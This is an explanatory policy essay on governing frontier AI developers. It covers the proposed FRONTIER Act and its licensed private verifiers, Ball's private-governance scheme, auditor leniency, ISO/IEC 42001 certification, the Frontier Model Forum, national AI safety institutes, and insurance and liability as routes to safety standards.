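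The effect on state laws may matter more than any of this. The June draft would have suspended for three years any state laws on how developers build models. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. Developers that now answer to several governments would then answer mainly to one, and state legislatures could not step in if the federal government lost interest.

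Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models.

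Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could then veto any bill that passes. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists rival proposals, including a testing process led by NIST and a pause on advanced AI until Congress creates a new safety agency. Outside audits may have the best chance. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates support them.

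### Licensed private verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations would do most of the checking. The idea goes back to a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their proposal, a government would license several private regulators and require each company to choose one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and companies could switch between them.

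In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a commission would license private bodies to oversee AI developers. Some commissioners would come from government agencies, and Congress and the president would appoint the others. A developer that joined would have to meet a private body's safety and security standards and pass an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and would remain liable for what it did with its own models.

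Ball wants the commission to have narrow powers and no general authority to make rules, partly to keep politics out. Several private bodies could try different methods at once and change them faster than an agency could. An administration that disliked one body's findings would still have to deal with the others.

The objection is that the company chooses the arrangement and the victim doesn't. Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account. She could sue the fraudster if he were found, but she could sue the developer only if its safeguards were grossly careless. Ball replies that phone companies aren't liable for frauds committed by phone, and that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay out in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. He accepts that some people think ordinary tort law works better and interferes less, and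 he wants companies to be free to choose it. He also suggests weaker forms of protection, such as covering only incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, followed a similar plan. An early version would have had the state's attorney general designate the private bodies, and certification would have given developers a defence against some legal claims. The bill did not pass that year. Illinois's frontier AI law requires audits.

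The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would make verification compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time so the developer could not hide a bad report from the government. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the verifier's advice, although Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

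Verifiers would have to decide whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promised benefits worth $50 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass, but with a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss would be $100 billion and it would fail. Current tests are far too imprecise to tell these cases apart, so the decision would depend heavily on the judgment of a private firm paid by the developer.

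### Who audits the auditors

Auditors who depend on their clients for work have a reason to be lenient. Evidence of this comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for some plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other engineers recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and those plants also cut their pollution.

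Neither Ball's proposal nor the FRONTIER Act adopts random assignment or central payment. Ball relies on a collective penalty to stop companies from all choosing the most lenient body. If the commission revoked a body's licence, every company the body had certified, including the careful ones, would lose protection from lawsuits.

Suppose each company has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of causing a scandal serious enough for its verifier to lose its licence. A company that is its verifier's only client then faces a 2 per cent risk of losing protection. If five companies share a verifier, the risk for each rises to almost 10 per cent, which gives them a reason to use different verifiers. But the commission might hesitate to strip protection from most of the industry at once. If it did so in only one case in five, each company's risk would fall back to about 2 per cent, and sharing a lenient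 verifier would be no riskier than being its only client.

In 2002 the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it with destroying documents about its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and the number of giant accountancy firms fell from five to four. A regulator would be cautious about any action that could reduce the number to three. The market for AI verifiers would start out much smaller, so regulators could face the same difficulty sooner.

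Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if a model it had verified turned out not to have achieved acceptable risk mitigation. A verifier could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers a reason to put unwelcome findings in writing. Commerce could also order a second assessment to check an earlier one, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on verifiers' independence.

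The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and the bill's section on verification doesn't require it to change verifiers periodically. Commerce might be able to add such a rule through its power to regulate conflicts of interest. The bill also takes away most of the courts' role in checking verifiers. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". A verifier that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance would not count as having committed wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, but this much leaves the government as almost the only judge of whether they do it well.

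Fathom is a non-profit that has promoted the verifier model, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. Fathom (2026) praised the bill because it doesn't write one testing method into law and lets the government revoke licences. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Either plan would make developers much less dependent on government testers but completely dependent on government licensing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after Commerce first licenses one that can take on clients. An administration could therefore keep the whole system from taking effect by never licensing anyone, without repealing the law, unless a court intervened.

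The voluntary market has the opposite weakness, because developers can withdraw from it. The Associated Press notes that they can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using their evaluations. The auditors that developers are to hire under the White House Accord do not need a licence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells these assessments and would benefit from a rule restricting the work to qualified firms, but she is right that the Accord leaves both undefined.

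### International and industry standards

A company can also get a certificate that no single government controls. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, describes how a company should manage its use or development of AI. The company writes a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects what goes wrong. An outside certifier audits these arrangements and checks them again each year. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic have certificates. A certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular model is safe.

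A change of government in Washington or London doesn't affect the text of an ISO standard. States are still involved, because ISO's members are national standards bodies, some of which are government agencies. China's member, the Standardization Administration, co-issued GB/T 45654. Certifiers also need accreditation, which in the EU comes from a national accreditation body. EU law requires each country to have only one.

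Companies seek certificates mostly because their customers ask for them, so demand could last without legal recognition. But governments may also help create that demand. Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson studied how certificates for the older ISO 9000 quality management standards spread through 85 countries between 1993 and 1998, and found that governments and foreign multinationals were the main sources of pressure to adopt them. Pressure from multinationals would continue if a government lost interest, but the study doesn't show how much demand would remain without the state.

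ISO/IEC 42001 may soon provide better evidence. Colorado's 2024 AI law named it and NIST's framework as ones companies could rely on, while the EU rejected it for the AI Act and commissioned EN 18286 instead. A company selling high-risk AI in Europe now has a legal reason to follow EN 18286 but only a commercial reason to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If many companies keep both, that would suggest that customers value the certificate apart from any legal benefit.

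Private schemes are also combining checks on management with tests of products. Desai describes a joint offering by the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and other controls, with AIUC's certification, which includes technical tests repeated every quarter. These tests are much more frequent than the annual audit Ball proposes, which suits products that change within months.

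Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, in 2023. It publishes reports on subjects such as assessing dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It can draw on unpublished knowledge that a government committee would struggle to obtain. But it issues no certificates, and members can ignore its advice without losing anything, a problem Responsible Care also had in its early years.

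The Forum cannot entirely avoid the state either, because competitors who agree to limit what they sell may break antitrust law. Ball argues that developers who share safety information need a third party between them, a government or a private governance body. A forum that only shared research would face little antitrust risk, but one that asked members to delay a dangerous model would need legal advice and perhaps government approval.

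### Several governments testing at once

The British AI Security Institute is the strongest evidence that a standard-setter can be influential without legal power over companies. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models and publish some of its findings when they release them. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. It shares its work with regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings can reach officials who have legal powers.

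Parallel testing has already helped once. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published reports on them. The British institute kept publishing after the American centre stopped in 2026, so the public still had a government's findings on some of the same companies' models. The British institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so other testers could keep using it if a British government closed the institute.

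The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024, has a much wider reach than any one government. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint exercises on testing models in different languages and on testing AI agents. These exercises are useful because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach different results, and a developer could then quote the more favorable one.

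Most of the institutes cannot require developers to provide a model. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which has powers under the AI Act. Developers also have less reason to cooperate with a small country's institute than with one whose expertise or home market they need.

The institutes all depend on the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Suppose that each of three institutes independently has a one-in-five chance of publishing nothing in a given year. All three would publish nothing in only one year in 125. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the US government cuts off foreign access to unreleased American models, which would stop all three. The chance that none of them publishes rises to nearly 6 per cent, or about one year in 17. Almost all of that risk comes from the US government, so adding more institutes would hardly reduce it.

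Export controls like those that forced two Anthropic models off the public market in June 2026 could in principle stop a developer from giving a foreign tester access. Politics also limits which countries join. According to FedScoop, the draft Great American AI Act directed American agencies to build coalitions on standards with "like-minded governments" and expressly excluded China. China has leading developers of its own, and none of the ten founding members can require them to submit a model before release in China.

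### Insurance and liability

Insurers have sometimes set safety standards because they had to pay for accidents. In the 1890s, American fire insurers worried about electrical equipment funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It tested products and wrote standards for them, and manufacturers wanted its mark because insurers and shops did. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to developers that passed its tests and refuse to cover reckless ones. It could also tighten its terms at each annual renewal without waiting for a legislature to revise the law.

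After UL's private standard succeeded, public authorities took it up and made it harder to ignore. Local electrical codes now often require products that a recognised laboratory has tested, and OSHA decides which laboratories count as recognised for equipment used at work.

Insurance depends even more on courts. A developer buys liability cover because someone might sue it and win, so the protection from lawsuits in Ball's proposal would remove much of the reason to buy it. The two designs therefore partly conflict, and a legislature would have to choose between letting verifiers' certificates replace liability and requiring developers to insure against it.

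Unpredictable liability also causes problems. According to Ball, uncertainty about American tort law had caused a panic in the insurance market by the 1980s. Vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and towns couldn't afford insurance, and some couldn't get it at all. Something similar may be starting to happen with AI, since in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

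Catastrophes are even harder to address through liability and insurance. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are no records of AI disasters on the scale that lawmakers fear. A developer that caused a trillion-dollar loss would also go bankrupt long before paying in full, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent one. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make companies pay for that risk through extra damages in smaller cases. For example, if a company's practices created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion. If those practices would probably also lead to ten smaller lawsuits over the same kind of failure, courts could add $100 million to the damages in each. The company or its insurer would then have a reason to fix the problem in advance.

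American courts might not allow this. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's actual loss would rarely be constitutional. If the victims in each of those lawsuits had lost $5 million, an extra $100 million would be 20 times their loss. The scheme could use a different kind of charge, but a legislature would have to create it.

Nuclear power shows how a state can support a private insurance market for enormous risks. A 1957 American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared fund. The law limits their total liability, and Congress would have to decide how to handle losses above the limit. Private insurers have a real part in the system, but they joined it on the understanding that the government would deal with the worst case.

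### Where private standards still meet the state

Supporters of private standards sometimes suggest that they would put safety beyond the reach of politics. In practice each arrangement relies on public institutions:

| Arrangement | Courts | Licences and official recognition | Public buyers or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers under Ball's proposal | Apply the protection from lawsuits | A commission licenses each body | Not essential |
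| Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Impose penalties on developers | Commerce licenses each verifier | Licensing needs a staff and budget |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Hear disputes over contracts that require one | Accreditation bodies, some with public authority | Tenders could require a certificate |
| SOC 2 examinations | Hear claims against careless accountants | State boards license the accountants | Agencies may ask suppliers for a report |
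| Frontier Model Forum | Decide whether cooperation breaks antitrust law | None | None |
| Insurance | Decide who has to pay | State regulators license insurers | Governments may have to cover the largest losses |

Some of these public institutions are much less exposed to politics than others. A president can replace a commerce secretary in a day, and the secretary's department could then stop licensing verifiers. SOC 2 reports depend on government almost as much as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would, but no single official could halt them, because nobody can quickly replace the judges in fifty states or the boards that license accountants there. The Forum depends least on the state but also has the least power to compel developers to act.
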